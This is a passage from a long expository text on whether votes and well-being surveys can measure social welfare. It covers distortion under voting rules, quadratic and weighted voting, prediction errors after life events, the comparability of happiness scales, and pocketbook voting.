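In the housing referendum, the chosen option a is defeat, and the majority N is 90 voters. At the switching point, a public spirit of 0.099, the rejected option can have at most 11.1 times the welfare of the chosen one, which is exactly the ratio in this example (1,000 to 90). If everybody had a public spirit of 0.2, a majority of 90 could not reject an option with more than 5.4 times the welfare of the one it chose.

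With many options, the limit depends on the rule. The Copeland rule selects the option that beats the most others in two-way majority votes. Its winner either beats the best option or beats a third option that beats the best one, allowing for ties. At least half the voters support the winning option in each of these comparisons, so the inequality limits the loss in each, and when there are two comparisons the limits multiply. The resulting limit does not depend on the number of options. Under plurality rule with m options, the winner may be the first choice of only one voter in m, so the limit grows with m.

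| Everyone's public spirit | Plurality, 10 options | Plurality, 100 options | Copeland, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 91 | 901 | 361 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 301 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 101 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 4.3 | 34 | 2.8 |

A constant limit on distortion can still be a weak guarantee. At a public spirit of 0.1, Copeland could select an option with less than 1 percent of the best option's welfare, and with only ten options, plurality has a lower limit on distortion than Copeland. Under some rules, public spirit doesn't reduce the worst-case distortion. For example, under the veto rule, where the option with the fewest last places wins, distortion is unlimited unless people are completely selfless.

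Not everyone has to be public-spirited. The housing measure passes if 41 of the 90 owners have enough public spirit to vote yes, even if the other 49 are completely selfish. Flanigan and colleagues show that the distortion of Copeland's rule has a limit as long as fewer than half the voters are selfish, although the limit rises as the selfish share approaches one half.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to overcome. Owners who think a renter would gain only 5 will vote no, however public-spirited they are. The model allows for such errors, but its upper limit on distortion rises as the errors grow. Flanigan and colleagues recommend public deliberation partly because it may teach voters about other people's needs as well as make them care more.

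More public spirit can make the result of a particular election worse. Suppose 40 people would each gain 5 from plan A, and 35 would each gain 1 from plan B. Another 25 would each gain 1 from plan C and 0.9 from plan B. The total gains are 200 for A, 57.5 for B and 25 for C. If everyone is selfish, A wins under plurality rule with 40 votes. If everyone has a public spirit of 0.3, supporters of C switch to B, which they like almost as much and has a higher average gain. B then wins by 60 to 40. At a public spirit of 0.4, the same people switch to A, and A wins again. With three or more options, more public spirit can worsen the result under every voting rule, unless the rule makes one voter a dictator or sometimes selects an option that everybody likes less than another.

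Concern for others improves a count of rankings because it changes the votes of people with the least at stake first. A vote doesn't show how much the voter stands to gain or lose, so an owner who would lose 1 cancels out a renter who would gain 100. If owners also care about average utility, even a little concern is enough to change their votes, because the difference in the average is 9.1 and their own loss is only 1. A renter would need more concern for others to give up a gain of 100 if the other option had the higher average, so votes begin to reflect how much people stand to gain or lose.

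A sum of reported amounts already contains that information. If everyone has the same public spirit, adding up their values vᵢ(a) gives exactly sw(a), so the concern changes nothing. If public spirit varies, the total becomes

the sum of (1 − γᵢ + average γ) × uᵢ(a) over everyone,

which gives less weight to the interests of more generous people. Suppose the renters care only about the average and the owners care only about themselves. The average γ is 0.1, so a renter's utility has a weight of 0.1 and an owner's has a weight of 1.1. The reports total 100 for passage and 99 for defeat, and a true gain of 910 looks like a gain of 1. Sympathy for particular people causes a related error, since it counts their gains more than once.

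Rankings of individual projects aren't enough to determine how a town should spend its budget, even if voters are perfectly public-spirited. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) considers towns where residents vote on which public projects to fund. Suppose a town can afford either one bridge or ten cycle paths, and everybody agrees that the bridge is better than any single path. If the bridge is worth 100 and each path is worth 99, the town should build the paths, which are worth 990 in total. If each path is worth only 1, the rankings are the same, but the town should build the bridge.

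Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the best achievable distortion for deterministic rules grows in proportion to the number of projects, m. They suggest asking residents to rank whole packages instead, such as "the bridge" and "all ten paths". Ranking at most m carefully chosen packages limits distortion to the order of the square root of m. A two-round vote, in which the first round determines which packages appear in the second, can reduce it further.

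### Ballots that make strong preferences costly

Another approach lets people cast more votes on what matters to them, but makes them give something up for the extra votes. Under quadratic voting, which the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed for political decisions, people buy votes at a total price proportional to the square of the number they buy. If one vote costs a penny, ten cost £1 and a hundred cost £100.

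Because v votes cost v² pence, each additional vote costs more than the last. A person who already has v votes pays about 2v pence for another, and stops buying when that exceeds what the improved chance of winning is worth to them. Suppose each extra vote is worth 2 pence to an owner and £2 to a renter. The owner buys 1 vote and the renter buys 100, so the housing measure passes by 1,000 votes to 90, as it would if the city knew everyone's stakes. If every vote had the same price, people would have no such reason to buy votes in proportion to their stakes.

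This works only if money is worth the same to everyone, as Flanigan and colleagues point out. A poorer person gives up more well-being with each pound they spend and therefore buys fewer votes. If a pound mattered 12 times as much to a renter as to an owner, each renter would buy about 8 votes instead of 100. The ten renters would have about 83 votes between them and lose to the owners' 90.

Voters can instead use a fixed allowance of voting power that nobody can buy. The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes let people save votes from one decision and use them on a later one that matters more to them. Flanigan and colleagues analyse a similar system in which people vote on several issues at once and divide their voting weight between them, with the squares of each person's weights adding up to at most 1. Under certain assumptions, people do best by dividing their weight in proportion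 to their stake in each issue.

Suppose the city votes on building heights and road repairs together. Each renter has stakes of 100 in housing and 1 in roads, while each owner has stakes of 1 in housing and 100 in roads. A renter then puts a weight of almost 1 on housing, and an owner puts about 0.01. The housing measure passes by about 10 weighted votes to 0.9.

The choice of issues matters as much as the ballot. If each owner's stake in roads were also only 1, they would each put about 0.71 of weight on each issue. Their weight on housing would then total about 64, and the renters would lose. An equal allowance shows which issue matters most to a person, but not whether any issue matters much to them. Flanigan and colleagues therefore recommend combining issues so that everyone has a similar amount at stake overall. If those overall stakes differ by at most a factor of δ, the distortion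 on each issue is at most δm² under plurality rule.

Their analysis also assumes that people vote honestly, have no idea how others will vote, and think that doubling their weight on an issue doubles their chance of deciding it. Real voters often know which side is ahead. Renters who expect to lose the housing vote badly may put their weight on roads, where they have a better chance. The city would then underestimate how much housing matters to them.

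## Whether people judge their own welfare accurately and their errors cancel

People surveyed about how much they stand to gain or lose may not know. Pivato's theorem shows that a planner can still average their reports to estimate social welfare, as long as their mistakes are independent and average to zero. Real mistakes often break both conditions, and a short formula gives the resulting error.

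Suppose n people report how an option would affect them. Their errors have an average of b, which is the bias, and individual errors spread around that average with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between two people's errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The expected squared error of the average report is then

b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/n.

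The last two terms come from squaring the sum of the n individual deviations from b. This gives n squared deviations, which average s², and n(n − 1) products of two different people's deviations, which average rs². Dividing the total by n² gives the two terms.

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. With 1,000 people, a spread of 2 and no bias, the typical error is 0.063 if r is 0 and 0.635 if r is 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any two people's answers, but it makes the 1,000 people about as informative as ten independent ones. Asking a million people with the same correlation would reduce the typical error only to 0.632.

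Bias and correlation are both forms of shared error, but bias would recur every time the city repeated the survey. A correlated error might be temporary, as when a week of bad news lowers everyone's answers this month but not next month. Neither affects the comparison between two options if it changes people's ratings of both equally. If gloomy residents rate both life with tall buildings and life under the present limit one point too low, the difference between the ratings is still correct. For a choice between options, the formula should therefore use errors in the reported difference.

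People can report on their welfare by predicting it, describing how they feel now, or remembering how they felt. In the city's housing survey, people predict their welfare, because nobody has lived with the new buildings yet.

### Predicting life after a loss

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) compares people's predictions of their life satisfaction with what they later reported. The data come from a German survey that interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years.

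The researchers compared each person's prediction at their first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later. They measured both against the same person's answers from more than three years before the event, so that lifelong pessimism would not look like a mistake about the event.

| Event | Change in satisfaction in the first year | Change people expected after five years | Change they reported after five years | Prediction error |
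|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Job loss when a plant closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |

(Rounding explains the differences of 0.01.) People expected the effect of each event to fade, but they failed to foresee between a third and a little over half of the fading. The evidence is weaker for disability and marriage, where the errors were significant only at the 10 percent level. After separation and divorce, people made no systematic error.

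For widowhood, the standard error of the estimate is 0.12. Interviewing four times as many widows and widowers would cut that to about 0.06, but they would still underestimate their recovery by about 0.63.

The error was almost the same, 0.63, among people who remained widowed for at least five years, so it probably doesn't arise because people misjudged their circumstances instead of their feelings, as when a widow expects to stay alone and then meets someone. The error was more than twice as large for plant closures as for unemployment in general. Because closures put cheerful and gloomy workers alike out of work, this is evidence against the explanation that gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs. People who stayed unemployed for five years are an exception. They did not adapt and, if anything, had been too optimistic, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

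The errors also change which losses rank as worse. People expected widowhood to do more lasting harm than disability, but five years later widowed people had returned to their earlier satisfaction and disabled people had not. Widowhood was much worse in the first year, but the total loss across the six yearly interviews after each event was 1.9 points for widowhood and 2.8 for disability. A health service that relied on predictions could therefore spend too little on conditions that people do not get used to. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* names mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples.

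The widowed people may not have recovered, but only lowered their idea of what a 7 means. This is close to the worry about adaptive preferences. Odermatt and Stutzer tested it using people's later ratings of how satisfied they had been a year earlier. If the meaning of a 7 had changed, these ratings should have differed from the ones people gave at the time, but they found no significant difference after widowhood or unemployment. The ratings would also match if people remembered the number they gave the year before, though few people are likely to remember it.

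Errors of this kind can affect a whole population at once. Odermatt and Stutzer cite research by Frijters and colleagues, who found that after the fall of the Berlin Wall, East Germans at first expected to become much more satisfied than they did. Their predictions improved substantially within about five years. Voters in a referendum on a major reform have to make the same kind of prediction, usually without having lived through anything like it.

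### How much of the error comes from the question

Psychologists call people's predictions of their own future feelings affective forecasts. The tendency to overestimate an event's emotional effect is called the impact bias, and psychologists disagree about how large this bias is.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that many experiments had asked people to predict one thing and report another. In a typical experiment, people imagine an event, such as an election result, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. After the event, they report how happy they feel in general, with no mention of the election. Because they have just imagined the event when they make their prediction, people may take the first question to mean how they will feel when thinking about the result.

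The researchers tested this with 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in 2008. They predicted their feelings three weeks before the election and reported them one to three days after it. When asked how happy they were in general, McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were less happy. But when asked how happy they were about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted accurately and Obama's had slightly underestimated their happiness. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. Some of that 0.89 must reflect the difference between the two camps, since anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be more pleased.

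In a second study, three quarters of the students asked to predict their happiness "in general" said they had taken the question to mean their happiness when the election came to mind. A third study tried to prevent this misunderstanding by first asking some students separately how they would feel about their exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, those who weren't asked these questions first had predicted a happiness of 4.4 on a nine-point scale and later reported 6.4. Those who were asked had predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, an error about two thirds smaller.

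Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their later feelings in general by 0.80 standard deviations, but their later feelings about the event by only 0.37. Wilson and Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. Excluding those experiments, they estimated the overestimate of feelings about the event at 0.53.

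Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that the gap between the two kinds of question remained even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes. They also ran an experiment using a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted that their bad feelings after reading the whole story would be 4.9 out of 9. Readers reported 4.3 immediately afterwards, which was not significantly different, but only 2.9 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. People therefore appeared to have overestimated their reaction only when it was measured after the video.

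Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their feelings in general. For estimates of welfare, this matters more than what the two sides disagree about, because a hedonist would add up feelings in general. In one study that Levine and colleagues describe, people kept electronic diaries of their emotions before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months later, they felt intensely sad, anxious and angry when asked about the attacks, but their everyday emotions were no different from before. A resident could likewise answer "how unhappy would you be about the tower?" accurately, and the answer could still greatly overstate how much the tower would lower their happiness over a year.

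If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the better option would still have the higher total. But people adapt to some things and not others, so they may exaggerate by different factors. Suppose the owners expect to mind the towers forever but stop noticing them within a year, while the renters never get used to losing their homes. The owners could then overstate their losses twelvefold, enough to reverse the housing decision, as the same overstatement did when a leaflet misled them.

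### Asking people who have already been there

People can sometimes predict their own reaction better from a stranger's experience than from a description of what will happen to them. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) showed this in two small experiments. In the first, women went on a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time magazine, each woman first received either his photograph and a short profile, or another woman's rating of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. The women who saw the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The second experiment found the same for students who were about to receive an evaluation from a peer.

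Participants wrongly expected the descriptions to be more useful. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers later replicated the results in a Korean sample and found that people trusted friends' reports more than strangers', although both were equally useful.

This is a reason to collect reports of experience rather than predictions where possible, and the German figures suggest how much a planner might gain. Suppose newly widowed people underestimate their satisfaction in five years by 0.63. The average of their predictions will be wrong by at least that much, no matter how many people the planner asks. If people who lost a spouse five years ago give ratings with a standard deviation of 2, an average of ten ratings is also typically off by 0.63, and an average of a hundred is off by 0.2. This comparison assumes that reported satisfaction is accurate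 and that the two groups are alike.

The second assumption is often hard to satisfy. The students in Gilbert's experiments resembled each other, and their experiences lasted only minutes. A city considering taller buildings could survey people in another city that already has them, but it would have to ask renters and owners separately. It would also have to find the renters who left, because a survey of current residents would miss those whom the new buildings drove out and might make the policy look better or worse than it was.

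Levine and colleagues cite evidence that people remember the peak intensity of an emotional episode better than its duration. Someone who looks back on two years of construction noise may therefore give it little more weight than two months of equally loud noise. Since many people share this tendency, averaging their judgments would not remove the error. But the wording of the question again explains part of this error. In a study by Ariely and Loewenstein, people paid more attention to duration when the context made it clear that duration was relevant.

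Memory for overall satisfaction may be better. In a study by Prati and Senik, described in the forum discussion *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, Germans chose which of nine drawings best showed how their satisfaction had changed over time. The drawings included a flat line, a rise, and a rise followed by a fall. Their choices closely matched the ratings they had given over the years.

### Whether one person's 7 equals another's

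Reports of present experience avoid errors of foresight and memory, but adding them up requires two further assumptions, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out. First, each step on the scale must represent the same difference in feeling, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Second, a 7 must mean the same thing to different people and at different times.

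*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that surveys cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group B. Group A is happier on average. But the survey only records whether people are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". If each person's true happiness were instead e (about 2.7) raised to the power of their original value, people would stay in the same order and give the same answers. The averages would be 4.5 for group A and 6.9 for group B, because the new scale stretches the top end, where group B has more people.

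Bond and Lang found that several well-known results depend on this choice of scale. One is the effect of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods. Another is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer ones in the same country, but countries do not become happier as they grow richer. In nine areas of happiness research, the data did not allow groups to be ranked without assuming a particular scale.

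Their argument shows that the order can change, but not that the scales needed to change it are realistic. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings are to cardinal, rather than whether they are exactly cardinal. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) provides evidence on this from about 700,000 observations in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave low ratings to their neighbourhoods, partners or jobs were more likely to leave them, and those who gave low ratings to their health were more likely to go to hospital. Someone who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 percent chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*.

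The relationship was close to a straight line, so each extra point reduced the chance of leaving by about the same amount. We would expect this if the steps on the scale were equal. It is not proof, because a curved relationship between ratings and feelings could offset an opposite curve between feelings and actions. But this would have to happen for jobs, marriages, homes and health in three countries, which seems unlikely. The finding is weaker evidence on whether one person's 7 equals another's. Kaiser says in Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour* that the finding may not hold in poorer countries.

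*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) used experiments to estimate how unequal the steps are and found only mild departures from equality. It then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being. Departures of that size rarely changed whether something appeared to raise or lower well-being, but they made comparisons between the sizes of two effects unreliable.

Suppose a clinic would raise 100 people's satisfaction from 2 to 4, and a park would raise 180 people's from 7 to 8. The clinic would add 200 points and the park 180, so the clinic does more good if every point represents the same amount of well-being. But if a point near the top of the scale represents 1.2 times as much well-being as a point near the bottom, the park does more good, by 216 to 200. Both projects help people in either case, but which one helps more depends on how much well-being each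 point represents.

This is a serious limitation for decisions that create winners and losers, because a city has to compare the size of the gains and losses. Slightly unequal steps would not change the result of the housing referendum, but they could change the result of a closer one.

### Correcting for how people use the scale

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to measure how each person uses a scale. They ask "calibration questions", which have the same objective answer for everybody, so that differences in the answers reveal differences in scale use. They describe each person's scale use with two numbers, a "shifter" for where the person centres their answers and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread them.

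Suppose Ann and Bob rate the darkness of three grey squares from 0 to 100. The true values are 20, 50 and 80. Ann gives these values, but Bob answers 40, 55 and 70, which is 30 plus half the true value. If both then rate their lives at 65, correcting for how they use the scale leaves Ann's answer unchanged and raises Bob's to (65 − 30)/0.5 = 70. The correction assumes that Bob rates his life the same way he rates grey squares. Benjamin and colleagues therefore distinguish rating habits that people bring to every question from those specific to one aspect of well-being.

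Shifters and stretchers affect a choice between options differently. If Bob rates his life under both options, the 30 he adds to each answer cancels out of the difference, but the halving makes his gain count half as much as it should. Like Pivato's conversion rates, differences in stretching average out in a large population if they are unrelated to how much people gain. But among about 3,350 online participants, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use that correlated with demographic characteristics. If renters as a group spread their answers less widely than owners, a large survey will understate renters' gains as much as a small one.

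The method is promising, but the evidence comes mainly from paid online workers. Evaluating the paper in The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Kaiser calls it a major methodological innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. The researchers plan a revised version with data from another American survey.

Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied how some people use only a few prominent numbers on a scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Less educated people do this more often. Someone whose satisfaction is an 8 may therefore answer 10. This helps explain why education appears to do little for life satisfaction, or even reduce it, once researchers adjust for income. The habit has also led researchers to underestimate how much people benefit from extra money. Both mistakes would matter to a government that used satisfaction ratings to decide between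 spending on schools and cutting taxes.

### What more respondents can correct

Changing a survey's design can reduce some errors that interviewing more people would not. Suppose a city interviews 1,000 people on the same day, and a shared mood gives their errors a correlation of 0.1. If individual errors have a spread of 2, the typical error in the average is 0.64, as before. If the city instead interviews 50 people on each of 20 days, and the mood on one day is unrelated to the mood on another, the typical error falls to about 0.15.

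| Source of error | Does a larger sample remove it? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal slips and moods | Yes | Asking the same person more than once |
| A mood that everyone shares that day | No | Interviewing on many different days |
| Overestimating lasting effects | No | Asking people who have lived with the outcome |
| Neglecting duration when remembering | No | Asking people how they feel at the time |
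| Differences in scale use unrelated to gains | Yes | Calibration questions |
| Differences in scale use between winners and losers | No | Calibration questions |
| Unequal steps on the scale | No | Checking whether the result holds on other plausible scales |

The usual margin of error covers only the errors in the rows marked "yes". A survey of 10,000 people with a standard deviation of 2 points would have a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 0.04 points. If its respondents were as mistaken about the future as newly widowed Germans were, the estimate would be off by about 16 times that margin.

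## Whether pocketbook voting adds up to a verdict on general welfare

Surveys of well-being reach a few thousand people, whereas millions vote in a national election, and some of those voters may be judging their own lives. Pocketbook voting means rewarding or punishing a government for changes in one's own finances, while sociotropic voting means doing so for the state of the national economy. The political scientist Morris Fiorina thought pocketbook voting was easy because citizens "need only calculate the changes in their own welfare".

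If Fiorina was right, an election could work like a survey of how people have fared. This would require that people vote based on their own finances and that their combined votes track what the government did for the population. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the second.

### Whether people vote on their own finances

In 1979, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' opinions of the national economy predicted their votes better than their opinions of their own finances did. Surveys in other countries found the same pattern. *Selfish and Prospective* (Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2008) reports that a 2007 review of about 400 studies found the evidence for pocketbook voting marginal at best.

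A selfish voter has a reason to watch the national economy, because national growth is better evidence of a government's competence than one person's pay rise. Attention to the national economy therefore doesn't show that voters care mainly about the common good. A person can also vote out of both self-interest and concern for the common good.

Gerald Kramer argued in 1983 that surveys of this kind understate pocketbook voting. Most changes in a person's income come from promotions, illness, divorce, retirement and other events that have little to do with the government. Suppose voters sensibly ignore these changes and respond only to the part of the change that the government caused. Call that part p and the rest r, and suppose the two are unrelated. If each unit of p raises support for the government by b, a researcher who can see only the total, p + r, will estimate the effect as

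b × variance of p / (variance of p + variance of r).

Dausgaard (2025) reports in *Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?* that Kramer guessed policy directly caused no more than 10 percent of the variation in people's incomes. At 10 percent, the survey estimate would be a tenth of the true effect of government-caused income changes on support. If an extra £100 a month in government money raised support for the government by 10 percentage points among recipients, the survey estimate would be only 1 point per £100.

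Questions about the national economy have a different problem. Everyone interviewed in the same month lives in the same economy, so if one person says it has improved and another says it has worsened, the difference must come from the people themselves. It may reflect what they read, where they live or which party they like. Government supporters tend to say the economy is doing well, so the answers would predict votes even if the economy had no influence on how people voted.

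Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, reduced the first problem by matching a survey about Sweden's 2010 election to tax records, which showed each household's income after taxes and benefits. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the national economy, and their own economic situation, had improved or worsened over the past year. The researchers used the tax records to predict how each person would rate their own situation, then used those predictions in place of the actual answers. This removed much of the influence of mood, misunderstanding and party loyalty.

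The table shows how much more likely people were to vote for the governing centre-right Alliance with each step up the scale. It covers about 510 working-age people in households whose membership had not changed since 2006.

| Measure of own finances | Effect of a better view of the national economy | Effect of better own finances |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | 18 points | 4.7 points |
| Prediction from income records | 15 points | 22 points |

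The survey answers alone reproduce Kinder and Kiewiet's pattern, but with the income records, personal finances matter at least as much as the national economy. The 22-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points. It may also be too high, because the predictions use people's income level as well as the change in it, and richer Swedes tend to vote for the centre-right regardless of how their income has changed.

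The researchers could not correct the national answers in the same way, because there was only one national economy. They found that those answers reflected party loyalty more than the answers about personal finances did. Among people with similar recorded incomes, Alliance voters rated their own finances about a quarter of a point higher than other voters did, and the national economy more than half a point higher.

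The reason people's finances change also seems to affect whether they support the government. In *When the Pound in People's Pocket Matters*, Tilley, Neundorf and Hobolt followed the same British people from year to year between 1991 and 2008. Under the Conservative government of the 1990s, 80 percent of the party's supporters stayed loyal the following year if they felt worse off, compared with 83 percent if they felt better off. The gap was much wider among supporters who attributed the change to government benefits, with 73 percent staying loyal if their benefits had fallen and 84 percent if they had risen. Under Labour, higher benefits also increased support for the government, but higher earnings made no clear difference.

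These people chose their own explanations, so some may have blamed the government because they already disliked it. *Promises, policies and pocketbook voting* (Elinder, Jordahl and Poutvaara, 2015) uses a cleaner test, based on two Swedish election promises. In 1994, the Social Democrats proposed cuts that would cost a family with two children under five about €150 a month. In 1998, they promised to cap childcare fees, which would save a typical family with two children enrolled about €113 a month. They won both elections and kept both promises.

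The researchers compared parents of children under five with parents of children aged 6 to 11, whom the reforms barely affected and who had previously voted in almost the same way. *Promise voters to pad their wallets, and they will listen* (Jordahl 2015) reports that, relative to the other parents, support for the left among parents of young children fell by 12.5 percentage points in 1994 and rose by 13.5 points in 1998. The three elections before 1994 showed no such differences. Parents of young children were 12 percent of the electorate, so each promise changed the left's national vote by about 1.5 points. According to Elinder and colleagues, that exceeds the winning margin in 5 of 19 Swedish postwar elections.

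This is good evidence that people respond when a policy clearly affects their finances. But the comparison leaves out how other voters reacted to the cost. Parents of older children pay taxes too, so subtracting their votes removes any reaction the two groups shared. A promise can win votes from the families it helps without making the population as a whole better off.

In a survey of Swedes that Jordahl cites, 33 percent said they voted mainly out of self-interest, although 60 percent considered it unethical. The true share of self-interested voters may well be higher.

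People can also distinguish what is good for them from what is good for the country. In *Processing macroeconomic signals*, Christensen, Persson and Schwenk (2025) asked people in Sweden, Germany and the United States to imagine a year with specified rates of growth, inflation and unemployment and a specified change in the stock market. They calculated how much each figure helped predict people's answers.

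| Figure | Share of prediction: own economy | Share of prediction: national economy | Share of prediction: vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 49% | 33% | 46% |
| Stock market | 35% | 24% | 14% |
| Economic growth | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Growth mattered much more to people's view of the country than to their view of their own finances, and its importance for their vote lay in between. This fits a mixture of pocketbook and sociotropic voting, but it is weak evidence about real elections because the votes were hypothetical and the researchers had just drawn attention to the economy. The shares also depend on the range of figures people saw.

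### How an election could add up gains and losses

An election can reflect the size of people's gains, even though ballots don't record amounts, if voters also have other reasons to like or dislike the government. A small gain wins over only people who were nearly undecided, while a large gain also wins over people with stronger objections.

The model of Elinder and colleagues makes this precise. In a simplified version, a person votes for the government if

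gain from its policies + liking for it on other grounds > 0.

Suppose the second term ranges evenly across the population from −w to w, whatever people gain, and that nobody's gain or loss exceeds w. Someone with a gain of g then votes for the government with probability ½ + g/(2w). Averaging over everyone gives

government's expected vote share = ½ + average gain/(2w).

The vote share therefore rises in proportion to the average gain, even though nobody reports an amount.

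Suppose that instead of holding the housing referendum, the city government allows taller buildings and then stands for re-election. People's other feelings about the government are spread evenly from −200 to 200. Each renter, who gains 100, has a 75 percent chance of voting for the government, and each owner, who loses 1, has a 49.75 percent chance. The government's expected vote share is 52.3 percent. A majority for the government is the correct result because the policy raised total welfare. In a large city with the same proportions of renters and owners, the government would almost certainly win.

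The referendum failed because every owner had a decisive reason to vote no. In the general election, people also vote on other issues, so a loss of 1 is too small to sway most owners, but a gain of 100 is large enough to sway many renters. Elections can therefore account for unequal stakes better than referendums.

The result depends on both groups being equally open to persuasion. If renters have strong party loyalties and owners do not, a given gain is less likely to change a renter's vote than an owner's. The government would lose if renters' feelings about everything else ranged more than about 11 times as widely as owners'. Parties that want to win have reason to favour groups whose votes are easy to change, whether or not those groups have the most to gain.

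### Whether private luck cancels

Kramer's objection was about what researchers could detect, but it also applies to voters if they respond to every change in their income, as Fiorina thought they did. For example, someone who gets a promotion may reward a government that raised their taxes.

Dausgaard measured how often this would happen, using a 2010–2019 survey of about 40,000 British households and a computer model of the tax and benefit system. The model calculates what a household's income would have been if the previous year's rules had stayed in force. If a household's income rises from £2,000 to £2,150 a month but would have risen to £2,180 under the old rules, the new rules cost it £30 and other events added £180. A voter who looks only at the £150 rise will reward the government for a policy that made them worse off.

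The median change in income due to policy was £26 a month, compared with £172 for all other causes. People who voted on their total change in income would have correctly rewarded or punished the government for its policies' effect on them only 58 percent of the time. They would have wrongly punished it 23 percent of the time and wrongly rewarded it 19 percent.

Many weak signals can add up to a strong one, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose policy adds £26 a month to everyone's income, while private luck follows a bell curve centred on zero with a typical size of £172. About 54 percent of people end up better off, so one person's change in income is only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to whether policy helped. But if everyone voted solely on whether they were better off, an electorate of 10,000 would almost always re-elect the government, even though about 46 percent would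 wrongly vote against it.

Averaging therefore answers part of Dausgaard's worry, provided that voters respond to how policy affects their income. There is little evidence in his data that they do. An extra £1,000 a month from any source was associated with a rise of only 0.15 percentage points in support for the governing party. When he separated the sources, voters gave no extra credit for income that came from policy. In one version of the analysis, an extra £1,000 from policy was associated with a fall in support of about 0.12 points. Dausgaard does not consider the negative result robust, and another version gave a slightly positive effect. But if people did turn against governments that raised their incomes, a larger electorate would make the wrong verdict more certain.

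One possible reason is that people hardly noticed what policy did to their finances. Their answers about how well they were managing shifted less than a third as much when policy changed their finances as when something else did.

This seems to conflict with Tilley and colleagues' finding that benefits matter more than earnings, but the two studies measure different things. A parent who loses child benefit because a child has grown up may report a cut in benefits, but Dausgaard does not count the loss as a policy effect because the rules have not changed. Tilley and colleagues show that people respond to changes they connect with the government, and Dausgaard's results suggest that this connection is often wrong.

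His measure of policy is also narrow, because it covers taxes and benefits but leaves out the effects of regulation, trade policy and the management of the economy. If a government's policies create jobs, the new wages fall under "other causes" in his model. Voters who respond to total income may therefore be less misguided than the 58 percent figure implies.

### Blame for events outside the government's control

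A worldwide recession does not cancel out across voters the way private luck does, because it lowers many people's incomes at once. If a recession costs everyone £50 a month in the earlier example, the average change becomes a loss of £24. About 46 percent of people end up better off, so the government loses the election even though its policies added £26.

Voters could avoid this mistake by allowing for events that the government did not cause. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that they do. Their best-known example comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. Achen and Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November, although no president could have prevented the attacks.

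The finding has not held up well. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined every recorded fatal shark attack in American history and found little sign that such attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways.

A similar dispute concerns college football. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local team shortly before an election helped the party in power. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes (2015) found that the apparent effect was stronger in counties where people were less interested in college football, and that professional games had no effect. They concluded that the original result was probably a coincidence. In 2018, Ethan Busby and James Druckman reproduced only some of the results of a different study, in which a college game had changed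 people's approval of the president.

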